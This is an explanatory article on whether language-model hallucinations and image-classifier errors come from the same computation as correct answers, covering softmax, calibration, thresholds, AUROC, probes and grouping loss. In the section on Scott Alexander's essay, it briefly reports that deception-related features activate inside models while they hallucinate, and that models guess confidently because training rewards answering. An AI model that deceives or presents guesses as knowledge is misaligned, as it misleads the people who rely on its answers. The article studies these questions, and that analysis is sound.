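# Probabilistic output in classifiers and language models, and whether errors arise differently from correct answers

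## What the claim says and the terms needed to test it

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes, for every possible next piece of text, the probability that it comes next. Both kinds of program compute numbers first, and a separate rule then turns the numbers into a label or a word. A language model's mistake is usually called a hallucination, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines as a plausible but false statement. Many writers on AI say that a hallucination is not a malfunction, despite what the word suggests, and that a model produces false answers in the same way as true ones.

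Mistral 7B, a small language model that anyone can download, gives both right and wrong answers about the ice hockey goaltender Dominik Hašek. When asked which team he played for, it correctly answers the Buffalo Sabres, and it gives the same answer on a second and a third try. When asked how many Stanley Cups he won, it answers four, but the correct number is two. On a later try it answers that he won none. The model computes its right and wrong answers with the same arithmetic and the same file of about seven billion numbers. According to the claim, nothing happened inside the model when it produced "four" that did not also happen when it produced "Buffalo Sabres".

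### Who makes the claim

The best-known version of the claim comes from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, who wrote on X in December 2023 that "in some sense, hallucination is all LLMs [large language models] do". Neowin's *Bug or a feature?* reports that Karpathy called the models "dream machines" whose dreams are started and steered by prompts, and said people call a dream a hallucination only when it is false. The Decoder's *Here is an interesting take on LLM hallucinations by Andrej Karpathy* reports that the same post described a language model as "100% dreaming" and a search engine as 0% dreaming, and therefore unable to produce anything new. Karpathy acknowledged that products such as ChatGPT have a hallucination problem worth fixing, since an assistant is a larger system built around a language model.

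In *Just noise in the neurons*, Chris von Csefalvay (2025) compares language models with classifiers, arguing that a model inventing a fact is no more mysterious than a classifier returning the wrong class, and that the ordinary word for this is "wrong". Von Csefalvay lists possible internal faults (an integer overflow, a mistake in the code, bad training, compromised hardware) and says that a hallucinating model has none of them. The research paper behind OpenAI's post, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), also traces hallucinations to errors in classification. But the data scientist Colin Fraser, interviewed in *How to outwit generative AI*, thinks text generators differ from classifiers because in use they have no correct next word to match.

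Other writers argue from the design of the models. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) holds that hallucinations follow from the same principles that let a model generalise beyond its training text, much as optical illusions follow from the normal workings of human vision. In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) attribute hallucination to the transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, which they describe as built to continue text coherently whether or not the continuation is true. Their example is a request to explain how Galileo's lessons influenced Aristotle. A model may respond with a fluent account, although Aristotle died nearly nineteen centuries before Galileo's birth. They concede that current models are less likely to make this mistake. They also report that the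 same model often gives the right dates if asked when each man lived, which is hard to reconcile with their view that the model's space of meanings has no structure for chronology. The model evidently stores the dates somewhere but uses them in response to only one of the two prompts.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, reaches a similar conclusion by considering how models are trained. In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026), Alexander compares the model to a pupil who answers every exam question because a blank earns no marks. The model starts with random weights and predicts the next piece of a text. The training procedure then adjusts the weights towards whatever would have been right. After trillions of repetitions the predictions are often good, but they are still guesses. Nobody can know which surname follows "my friend Mr.", so "Smith" is as good a guess as any.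 On this account, a model guesses all the time after its first training, and any later restraint has to be explained. Alexander attributes it to companies training the habit down. Alexander also says that features related to deception become active inside a model while it hallucinates, and nearly called the essay "Lies, Not Hallucinations". If that is right, the guess has the same origin as a good answer but differs from it in the model's internal activity. However, Alexander does not report how often the same features are active during true answers, so the observation does not establish that difference.

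### Why the computation alone does not make an answer right

Whether an answer is correct depends on both the answer and the world. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) formalize this in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture Adam Kalai gave at MIT. They split a set $X$ of possible statements into valid statements $V$ and erroneous ones $E$. The model is a probability distribution over $X$, and no term in it refers to this split. For a person's birthday, the date they were born belongs to $V$ and the other 364 dates belong to $E$.

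Suppose someone asks a model with fixed weights how many championships an active player has won, and it correctly answers "two" in the spring. The player wins a third in June. Asked the same question again, the model runs an identical computation and answers "two", which is now wrong. Inspecting the model could not reveal the difference, because only the player's record has changed. The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater similarly argue in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* that nothing in the process by which a chatbot produces text checks whether the text is true.

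Some internal state of a model might still accompany wrong answers more often than correct ones across thousands of questions, even though it fails as a sign of error in odd cases like the championship. Similarly, hesitation does not make a witness's testimony false, but a court may find that hesitant witnesses are wrong more often. Whether models have such a state is an empirical question, and testing it requires defining some terms.

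### Layers, hidden states and probes

Most current classifiers and nearly all language models are neural networks. A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many units called neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products and passes on the total, usually after a simple adjustment such as replacing a negative total with zero. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed afterwards, so the network applies the same weights in the same order to every input. But a neuron that passes on zero for one photograph may pass on a large number for the next, and in that sense different inputs can activate different parts of the same network.

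The hidden state is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer while processing an input. A language model has one such list for each token, which is a word or part of a word that the model takes as input or predicts. In a February 2026 class, the computer scientist David Bau (2026) used the name Miles Davis as an example. The network starts with one list for "Miles" and another for "Davis", and as these pass from the early layers to the late ones, the model retrieves which instrument Davis played.

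Researchers read hidden states with probes. A probe is a small classifier, separate from the model, which takes a hidden state as its input. The simplest kind computes a single score

$$s = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_nh_n + b$$

where $h_1, \dots, h_n$ are the numbers in the hidden state, and the researcher fits the weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and the constant $b$. To build a probe for correctness, a researcher puts several thousand questions to a model, saves a hidden state for each, marks each answer right or wrong, and adjusts the weights until $s$ tends to come out high for right answers and low for wrong ones. A threshold, meaning a cut-off on $s$, turns the score into a yes or a no. The real test comes with fresh questions that played no part in the fitting.

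In another class that month, Bau (2026) explained why a weighted sum can find correctness, or any other property, in a list of thousands of numbers. Networks work the same way internally, since every neuron is itself a weighted sum of what came before. Information that later layers can use therefore tends to be in a form that a probe can also pick up. The reverse inference is weaker, because a successful probe shows that the information is present in the hidden state, but the model may not use it when it answers.

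### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per category. These raw scores are the logits, and they can take any value, negative ones included. The softmax formula turns them into probabilities. For logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of category $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

where $e$ is the constant 2.718. Raising $e$ to the power of each logit makes every number positive, and dividing by the total makes them sum to one.

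Say that a network with three categories looks at a photograph of a cat and computes the following logits.

| Category | Logit $z$ | $e^z$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 3.0 | 20.09 | 0.786 |
| dog | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.175 |
| fox | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.039 |

The exponentials add up to 25.57, so the probability of "cat" is 20.09 divided by 25.57, or 0.786. If the rule is to take the most probable category, the output is "cat". Adding 10 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between the logits.

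A photograph of a fox could happen to produce the same three logits. Everything from the logits onward, including the softmax step, would then be identical, so the network would again output "cat", this time wrongly. The earlier layers could still differ, since many different hidden states can lead to the same three logits, and a probe on one of those layers might tell the cat from the fox.

A language model is also a classifier, one that repeatedly classifies a text by the token that should come next. Its categories are the tokens in its vocabulary, about 32,000 for Mistral 7B. Given the text "The number of Stanley Cups that Hašek won is", the network computes a logit for every token, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If only three tokens were possible, with logits of 3.0 for "four", 1.5 for "two" and 0 for "six", the probabilities would match the table above, with 79% for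 "four" and 17.5% for the correct answer, "two". A decoding rule then picks a token, the program adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text.

Von Csefalvay calls hallucinations a consequence of randomness in the model's output, but in this example a rule that always takes the most probable token, with no randomness, would still answer "four" every time. Alexander's remark that training does not punish wrong guesses is only roughly true of the first stage. The loss at that stage is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the training text. If that token is "two", the loss is about 1.74, compared with 0.24 if "two" had received the 79%, so training does penalize a confident miss. However, the model cannot leave the blank empty, because softmax probabilities always add up to 100%, and "I don't know" is a string of tokens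 that must compete for probability like any other.

### Three readings of the claim

The claim that "nothing different happened inside" can mean at least three things, and people who agree with the wording may disagree about which of them is true.

On the *same procedure* reading, right and wrong outputs come from the same weights and the same sequence of operations. Examining the program would support this reading if a single routine produced all answers, and would count against it if a separate routine or a hardware fault produced the wrong ones.

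On the *same pathway* reading, the same parts of the network produce both right and wrong answers. Researchers can test this by switching off chosen neurons or layers. The reading gains support if this disrupts both kinds of answer alike. Finding components that matter for one kind but hardly at all for the other would be evidence against it.

The *no internal trace* reading is that nothing inside the model distinguishes right outputs from wrong ones. Probes that do no better than guessing on new questions would support this reading, while a probe that reliably ranks right answers above wrong ones would be evidence against it.

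These claims differ in strength. If wrong answers regularly ran through different components, a probe could in principle detect which components were active, so if errors leave no internal trace, they must also use the same pathway as correct answers. But two answers can pass through the same components and still produce different values in them, so a shared pathway doesn't rule out a trace. The same procedure can produce right and wrong answers through the same or different pathways, and with or without a trace, because fixed weights can still send different inputs through different neurons.

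Von Csefalvay's list of absent faults and Karpathy's post support only the same-procedure reading. According to The Decoder, one remedy Karpathy listed is to decode uncertainty from a model's activations, the numbers its neurons pass on. That could work only if the activations contained some sign of uncertainty. Alexander's essay otherwise treats errors as ordinary guesses, but the deception features it describes would contradict the no-trace reading if they do separate false answers from true ones.

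*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) classifies text by what it is based on rather than by whether it is correct. It distinguishes text based on evidence, such as a retrieved document or an explicit calculation, from text based only on patterns learned in training, and defines the failure as presenting the second kind as if it were the first. By that standard, both of Mistral's answers about Hašek are the second kind, since the model had no document to consult for either. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) divides errors into two kinds. Semantic illusions disappear when the question is reworded without changing its meaning, which suggests that the model already had access to the right answer. Confabulations recur however the question is worded. If the two kinds arise differently, an experiment that pools all wrong answers could report an average that describes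 neither.

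## How an image classifier turns a score into a label

The simplest classifier has only two categories. For example, a wildlife researcher might use one to sort photographs from an automatic camera by whether they contain a bird.

### From pixels to a probability

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters the network as 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has one number for red, one for green and one for blue. The layers turn these numbers into hidden states, and the last layer turns the final hidden state into a single logit $z$, using the same kind of weighted sum as a probe. That hidden state usually contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an example. If they are 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0, the weights are 1.2, −0.6 and 0.4, and the constant is −1.1, then the logit is

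$$z = (1.2 \times 2.0) - (0.6 \times 0.5) + (0.4 \times 1.0) - 1.1 = 1.4$$

The sigmoid function converts the logit into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Since $e^{-1.4}$ is about 0.25, the score for "bird" is 1 divided by 1.25, or 0.80. A logit of zero gives 0.5, and negative logits give lower scores. The softmax formula reduces to the sigmoid when there are two categories and the logit for "no bird" is zero.

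Another photograph might have the hidden state 1.0, 0 and 3.25. Its logit is 1.2 + 0 + 1.3 − 1.1, which is again 1.4, so its score is also 0.80. As with the cat and the fox, one cannot tell from the score which hidden state produced it.

The sigmoid guarantees only that the result lies between 0 and 1. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes the sigmoid as a squashing function and notes that people also apply it to numbers that are not probabilities, such as a point's distance from a boundary. Only a comparison with real photographs can show whether 80% of the pictures that score 0.80 contain birds.

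### What the threshold discards

The program compares the score with a threshold $t$ and outputs the label "bird" if the score is at least $t$ and "no bird" otherwise. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both produce "bird", while 0.49 produces "no bird". The label shows which side of the threshold the score fell on, but not how far from it.

MegaDetector finds animals, people and vehicles in wildlife photographs. According to *Output Format*, a page of Microsoft's documentation for the program, it lists each object it detects with a category, a position and a confidence such as 0.93. By default it drops every detection below 0.2. If nothing remains, the image gets an empty list, so a photograph whose best candidate scored 0.19 looks the same in the results as one where nothing resembled an animal. Most projects set the threshold for animals between 0.15 and 0.3. A lower threshold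 misses fewer animals but produces more false alarms.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match frequencies. In symbols, with $Y = 1$ for a photograph that contains a bird and $S$ for the score,

$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = s) = s \quad \text{for every score } s$$

If the classifier is well calibrated, 80% of the photographs that score 0.8 should contain birds, and likewise for every other score. The idea comes from weather forecasting. One dry day doesn't refute a forecast of an 80% chance of rain, but over many such forecasts, it should rain about 80% of the time. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. Rain followed eight (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, so those forecasts were slightly too low. Downey reports in *Standing on the Threshold* that Zamba, a classifier for wildlife videos, gives generally well-calibrated probabilities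 that a video is blank.

Neural networks are often overconfident after training, meaning their scores are too extreme. The usual fix is to take labelled photographs that were not used in training, measure how often the classifier is right in each range of scores, and replace the scores with those frequencies. Isotonic calibration, a common version of this method, never reverses the order of two scores.

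Calibration also depends on where the photographs come from. Suppose the researcher calibrates the detector on a collection in which half the pictures contain birds, then moves the camera to a site where only one in five does. The network still computes the same score for the same picture. In the original collection, the odds of a bird at a score of 0.8 were 4 to 1. Empty scenes were as common as birds there but are four times as common at the new site, which cuts the odds to 1 to 1, so only 50% of the pictures that score 0.8 now contain birds. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved the general formula for this correction, which assumes that bird pictures and empty pictures each look the same at both sites.

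Calibration alone is a weak requirement. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, point out that a program can be perfectly calibrated while giving every input the same score. If 40% of the researcher's photographs contain birds, a program that always answers 0.4 is calibrated even though it ignores what is in each photograph.

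### One hundred photographs at two thresholds

Now take 100 photographs that all have a score of 0.8 from a calibrated detector. Eighty contain birds and 20 do not.

| Threshold | Label for all 100 | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | bird | 80 | 20 |
| 0.9 | no bird | 20 | 80 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 makes every right label wrong and every wrong label right. The network's weights, hidden states, logits and scores are the same in both rows, and only the final comparison with the threshold changes. If a wrong label had to come from a fault in the network, the fault would lie in 20 of the computations at one threshold and in the other 80 at the other. Cases like this one make Von Csefalvay's comparison of a hallucinating language model with a classifier that returns the wrong class persuasive.

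However, the same 80 photographs contain birds at both thresholds. If some neuron were more active for those 80 than for the other 20, it would be more active for right labels at a threshold of 0.5 and for wrong labels at 0.9. A probe trained to detect correctness at the first threshold would give exactly backwards results at the second, but it would still separate the two groups. The reversal shows that "right" and "wrong" depend on the threshold. It doesn't show whether the network's hidden states differ between the pictures with birds and the pictures without.

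### Choosing a threshold by cost

A threshold of 0.9 looks perverse when it makes 80 labels out of 100 wrong, but it can be the sensible choice. Let $c_{FP}$ be the cost of a false alarm (the label "bird" on an empty picture) and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a miss (the label "no bird" on a picture with one). If the probability of a bird is $p$, the label "bird" is wrong with probability $1-p$ and has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$. The label "no bird" has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$. "Bird" is the cheaper label when

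$$(1-p)\,c_{FP} < p\,c_{FN}$$

Adding $p\,c_{FP}$ to both sides gives $c_{FP} < p\,(c_{FP} + c_{FN})$, and so

$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}$$

With equal costs the threshold is 0.5. If a false alarm costs 4 and a miss costs 1, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. The 100 photographs are then exactly at the threshold, and either label costs 80 in total, because calling them all "bird" produces 20 false alarms at 4 each and calling them all "no bird" produces 80 misses at 1 each. If a false alarm costs 9 and a miss still costs 1, the threshold is 0.9. "Bird" would then cost 180 and "no bird" only 80, so "no bird" is the better label even though it is wrong for 80 of the 100 photographs. Elkan derives a slightly more general form of this rule, in which correct decisions can also have costs, and gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment although it is probably legitimate.

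The derivation uses the true probability, which nobody has. But *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that someone who can see only a calibrated score, and not the picture, can do no better than to apply the same threshold to that score. For uncalibrated scores, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues proved in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) that the best rule is to recalibrate first and then apply the threshold. As long as higher scores go with higher frequencies, moving the threshold has the same effect as recalibrating. If an overconfident detector gives 0.9 to pictures that contain birds 80% of the time, the researcher with costs of 4 and 1 can leave the scores alone and set the threshold at 0.9.

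A program could even be reliable at only one threshold. As *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes, someone who will always use the same threshold only needs to know whether a score is above or below it. Calibration across the whole range becomes useful when the costs change, because the researcher can then calculate the new threshold from the formula without retraining the network.

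### Measuring the score across all thresholds

With a lower threshold, the classifier finds more birds but raises more false alarms, so testing it at a single threshold only partly shows how good its scores are. Suppose four photographs with birds score 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40, and four without birds score 0.75, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. Lowering the threshold step by step gives the following results.

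| Threshold | Birds found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.78 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.72 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.60 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.42 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.35 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.20 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 0.05 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve, plots the share of false alarms on the horizontal axis and the share of birds found on the vertical axis. The area under it is called the AUROC. Here the curve has a height of 2/4 over the first quarter of the horizontal axis, 3/4 over the second and 1 over the rest, so the area is 0.81. The AUROC is also the share of pairs, each made of one bird picture and one empty picture, in which the bird picture has the higher score. Here that is 13 of 16 pairs, or 0.81. A detector that scored at random would average 0.5, and one that ranked every bird picture above every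 empty one would reach 1.0. The Ontario Ministry of Natural Resources used ROC curves on 193,226 images from a wildlife survey to assess how well MegaDetector could remove empty pictures before staff looked at the rest.

This ability to rank is called discrimination, and it is independent of calibration. Halving every score in the example would ruin any calibration the scores had but leave the AUROC at 0.81, because their order would not change. The program that always outputs 0.4 is calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5, counting ties as half.

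Studies of errors use the same calculation to compare correct labels with incorrect ones, ranking each label by the probability the network gave it. At a threshold of 0.5, six of the eight labels above are correct. The two mistakes are the empty picture at 0.75, labelled "bird" with probability 0.75, and the bird at 0.40, labelled "no bird" with probability 0.60. The correct label has the higher probability in eight of the 12 possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. At a threshold of 0.9, three labels are wrong, the correct label ranks higher in 12 of 15 pairs, and the AUROC is 0.80. The AUROC for birds is 0.81 at both thresholds. The threshold therefore partly determines how detectable a classifier's errors are, even when the network stays the same.

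The 100 photographs all score 0.8, so the score cannot rank the right labels above the wrong ones. The AUROC for correctness is therefore 0.5 at any labelling threshold.

### Rejecting uncertain inputs

The program could also decline to label some pictures and pass them to a person. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits the cost-based version of this idea to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Suppose that any wrong label costs 1, a right label costs nothing, and a rejection costs $c$, which is less than 0.5. The expected cost of "bird" is $1-p$, that of "no bird" is $p$, and that of rejection is $c$ whatever the picture contains. Taking the cheapest option gives Chow's rule:

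- label the picture "bird" if $p > 1-c$;
- label it "no bird" if $p < c$;
- reject it if $p$ lies between $c$ and $1-c$.

With $c = 0.2$, the program labels a picture "bird" if the probability of a bird is above 0.8 and "no bird" if it is below 0.2, and it rejects the pictures in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that the decision depends only on where the probability falls relative to these cut-offs, so 0.88 and 0.96 both give "bird".

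The same reasoning works when the two errors have different penalties. If the penalty is 4 for a false alarm, 1 for a miss and 0.4 for a rejection, "bird" has a lower expected penalty than rejection when $4(1-p) < 0.4$, which means $p$ is above 0.9, and "no bird" does when $p$ is below 0.4. The 100 photographs at 0.8 fall between these cut-offs, and rejecting them gives a total penalty of 40, compared with an expected 80 for either label.

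But the program can't use the score to tell apart pictures that share it, so to avoid 20 false alarms it also has to give up 80 correct labels. Chow's rule also assumes that the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when they are inaccurate, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections, and proposes a separate rejection threshold for each class. Language models can abstain on a similar principle.

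### Errors that no classifier can remove

Some errors would remain even if the score were perfect. A distant dark shape against the sky might be a crow or a leaf, and the pixels might be consistent with both. Let $X$ be the picture and $\eta(X)$ the true probability that it contains a bird, meaning the proportion of birds among all pictures with exactly those pixels. The best label for the picture is the more probable one, which is wrong with probability $\eta(X)$ or $1-\eta(X)$, whichever is smaller. Averaged over all pictures, this gives the irreducible error, also known as the Bayes error:

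$$\text{Err}^* = E\big[\min\{\eta(X),\, 1-\eta(X)\}\big]$$

If the true probability is 0.8 for each of the 100 photographs, any program that uses only the pixels will make at least 20 errors on average. A second picture taken a moment later, or a sound recording, might resolve some of the cases, so the error is irreducible only for a given kind of input.

This limit is hard to measure. One approach is to ask many people to label each picture and treat the split in their votes as $\eta$. Ushio and colleagues tested this approach on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, with the task of separating animals from everything else. About 50 people had labelled each image. The irreducible error calculated from their votes was higher than the error rate of a Vision Transformer, a network that misclassified only five of the images (0.05%). Since no classifier can beat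 the true limit, the estimate must have been too high. Ushio and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to how the labels were made. People voted on images that had already been shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, whereas the official labels came from searches for the original pictures. A picture that confuses people may still contain enough information for a network to classify it correctly.

The low error rate also implies that the true probability is close to 0 or 1 for almost every image in that test set. An intermediate score such as 0.8 on an image like these would usually reflect a limit of the network rather than ambiguity in the image.

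### What hidden states can add to the score

Whether a hidden state contains further evidence about errors depends on how the score $S$ relates to the true probability $\eta(X)$. Suppose first that they are equal. Let $H$ be a hidden state, or anything else that the network computes from the picture. Take all the pictures that share a particular score $s$ and a particular hidden state $h$. The proportion of them that contain birds is the average of their true probabilities:

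$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, H=h) = E[\eta(X) \mid S=s, H=h]$$

Every picture in this group has a true probability of $s$, because the score equals the true probability. The average is therefore $s$ as well, whatever $h$ is:

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, H=h) = s$$

The label depends only on the score and the threshold. A "bird" label is right with probability $s$, and a "no bird" label is right with probability $1-s$. Neither expression contains $h$, so a probe on the hidden states could not predict which labels are right any better than the score does.

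Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, proved this result for comparisons of people who did and did not receive a treatment. They showed that once a person's true probability of treatment is known, their recorded characteristics give no further information about whether they were treated. The statement above is the same result, with pictures in place of characteristics and birds in place of treatment. They also proved the converse, that a score has this property only if it determines the true probability. If two kinds of picture have the same score but different true probabilities, knowing which kind a picture is changes the odds that its label is right.

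Calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for that condition. Halving every score of a perfect detector would make it badly calibrated, but doubling the scores would recover the true probabilities, so hidden states would still add nothing. A calibrated detector, meanwhile, can give the same score to pictures with very different true probabilities. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a cancer test that assigns a risk of 0.6 to a group of people, 60% of whom have cancer. Everyone in one part of the group might have cancer, while only 20% of the people in another part do.

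The same can happen with the 100 photographs. Suppose that 60 were taken in daylight and all contain birds, while 40 were taken at dusk and half contain birds. A score of 0.8 is then calibrated, because 80 of the 100 contain birds. Suppose also that the daylight pictures have the hidden state 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0 from the earlier example, and the dusk pictures have 1.0, 0 and 3.25. Both hidden states give a logit of 1.4, which is a score of 0.8. At a threshold of 0.5, the program labels all 100 pictures "bird", and all 20 errors are dusk pictures. A probe that reads only the third number of the hidden state can distinguish dusk from daylight. It ranks right labels above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.5 for the score. It cannot do better because the dusk pictures with and without birds have the same hidden state.

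This information would also improve the decisions. With a penalty of 4 for a false alarm and 1 for a miss, any threshold on the score gives a total penalty of 80. Labelling the daylight pictures "bird" and the dusk pictures "no bird" produces 20 misses, for a total penalty of 20. Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2025) proved that hidden subgroups like these are most likely to increase the penalty when the calibrated score is close to the threshold, as it is here, and that changing the threshold cannot remove the added penalty.

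The average squared difference between score and outcome can be split into separate sources of error. For the 100 photographs, the average is $0.8 \times 0.2^2 + 0.2 \times 0.8^2 = 0.16$.

| Source | Meaning | Amount in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration loss | scores differ from frequencies | 0 |
| Grouping loss | pictures with different true probabilities share a score | 0.06 |
| Irreducible loss | the picture does not settle the answer | 0.10 |

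Recalibration can reduce only the calibration loss. Further information from the picture could remove the grouping loss, but a hidden state may not contain that information. For instance, if a network lost the difference between dusk and daylight in an early layer, no probe on a later layer would find it.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2022) looked for grouping loss in 15 image networks trained on ImageNet-1K, a large collection of photographs. They sorted images into bands by the network's confidence in its chosen category. Within each band, they used half the images to divide the hidden states of the second-to-last layer into regions, and the other half to measure the network's accuracy in each region. If the score had captured everything those hidden states contained about correctness, accuracy would have been about the same across regions. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys,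 tattoos and origami of the same kinds of object, accuracy differed substantially for most networks, even after recalibration. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the difference was small or absent. This doesn't prove that the score captured everything, because the method gives only a minimum estimate of grouping loss, and a finer division might reveal more.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2025) found a practical version of the same effect in text classifiers. They tested six networks on detecting hate speech in 14 collections of posts. Retraining the last layer, or fitting decision trees to the hidden states together with the score, led to better decisions than recalibrating the score alone. The hidden states contained useful information that was missing from the original score.

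Thresholding therefore supports the same-procedure reading, since one fixed sequence of operations produced every label in these examples. It has no bearing on the same-pathway reading, because the threshold acts only after the network has finished. It does not establish the no-internal-trace reading, even in the ideal case where scores equal true probabilities. With a threshold of 0.5, the label "bird" would then be wrong for 5% of pictures that score 0.95 and for 45% of those that score 0.55. The score is therefore an internal trace of likely error, and the threshold discards it. To rule out any trace, one would have to show that right and wrong labels have the same distribution of scores and that the hidden states add no information about errors. The ImageNet-R results show that the second condition can fail.

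## Which errors of image classifiers can be detected

Suppose the network that sorts pictures into cats, dogs and foxes labels two photographs of foxes as cats. For the first, the logits are 1.1 for "cat", 1.0 for "dog" and 0 for "fox", which makes the probability of "cat" 0.45. For the second they are 6, 1 and 0, and the probability is 0.99. The first photograph is close to the decision boundary, where the label changes from one category to another, and a slightly different exposure might have made it a "dog". The second is far from any boundary. A program that passes low-confidence pictures to a person would catch the first error and miss the second. (Confidence here means the probability that a network gives to the label it outputs.)

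### Confidence as an error detector

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) measured how well a network's confidence alone separates its right labels from its wrong ones. They ran trained networks on test images and calculated the AUROC of the highest softmax probability.

| Test images | Wrong labels | AUROC | Average confidence of wrong labels |
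|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.7% | 0.97 | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 5.0% | 0.93 | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 20.7% | 0.87 | 66% |

Wrong labels tend to have lower confidence than correct ones, but the confidence is misleading if taken literally. Wrong digit labels still had an average probability of 86%, and when Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to the digit network, its average confidence was 91%. They attribute these high values to the exponentials in the softmax formula, which turn small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities.

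A detector with a high AUROC can also produce many false alarms when errors are rare. On CIFAR-10, about 43% of the flagged images were errors and the rest had been classified correctly, averaged over cut-offs that catch anything from a few errors to all of them. With random flagging, 5% would be errors.

### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that newer networks were more accurate than older ones but much worse calibrated. The paper compared a five-layer network of a 1990s design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the newer network's average confidence was well above its own accuracy.

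They measured the mismatch with the expected calibration error. This sorts the $n$ test images into bands by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each band by its number of images $n_m$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|$$

If 60 of 100 images have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.80, and the other 40 have an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.65, the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, or 11%. Guo and colleagues measured a calibration error of 4.9% for the old network and 16.5% for the new one.

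Guo and colleagues explain overconfidence by noting that a network that already labels almost every training image correctly can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident in those labels, and that a larger network can reduce it further. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on the same images rose. Calibration was also worse in deeper and wider networks, with batch normalization (which rescales hidden states during training), and with a weaker penalty on large weights. Guo and colleagues do not claim to have shown that these changes cause overconfidence.

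Temperature scaling, the remedy they recommend, divides every logit by the same number $T$ before the softmax step:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

A researcher chooses $T$ using labelled images from outside the training set. Values above 1 make the probabilities less extreme. With $T = 2$, the classifier's confidence on the two fox photographs falls from 0.45 to 0.40 and from 0.99 to 0.88. On CIFAR-100, adjusting $T$ alone reduced the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%.

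The network still classifies both foxes as cats, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes which is largest. It therefore makes exactly the same errors as before. With two categories, the order of images by confidence also stays the same, and so does the AUROC for correctness. With more categories, some images can swap places in that order, but the logits are divided by the same number for the whole test set, with no adjustment for particular mistakes.

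Even with perfect calibration, about one in every 100 labels with a confidence of 0.99 would be wrong. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) corrected calibration with temperature scaling before searching for confident errors, to find systematic mistakes and not just the effects of poor calibration. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that even after temperature scaling, every model it tested became worse calibrated as the test images differed more from the training data.

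### Error detection in current vision models

The highest softmax probability, or confidence, is still hard to beat as a way to detect errors. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compared it with 18 published alternatives on 77 sets of altered or unusual images, including digitally corrupted photographs and ImageNet-R. On the three networks with detailed results, confidence had average AUROCs of 0.85, 0.85 and 0.83. Only one alternative did better, by 0.0002 on one network. Several methods that use hidden states did much worse, and some were no better than guessing on a Vision Transformer.

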